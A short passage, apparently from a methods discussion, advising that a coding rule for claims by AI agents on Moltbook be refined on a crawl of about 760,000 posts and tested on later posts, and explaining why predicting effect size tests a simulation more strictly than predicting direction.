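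The researcher should develop the coding rule on one set of data and test the predictions on another. *The Moltbook Files* lists a crawl with about 760,000 posts and 3.08 million comments up to 9 February. The researcher could refine the rule on that crawl and save posts from later months for the test.

Predicting the size of an effect is a stricter test of the simulation than predicting only its direction. If simulated agents make claims three times as often in threads that already contain a claim, a ratio near three on Moltbook would support the simulation. A ratio near one would suggest that agents there respond to something the simulation left out.
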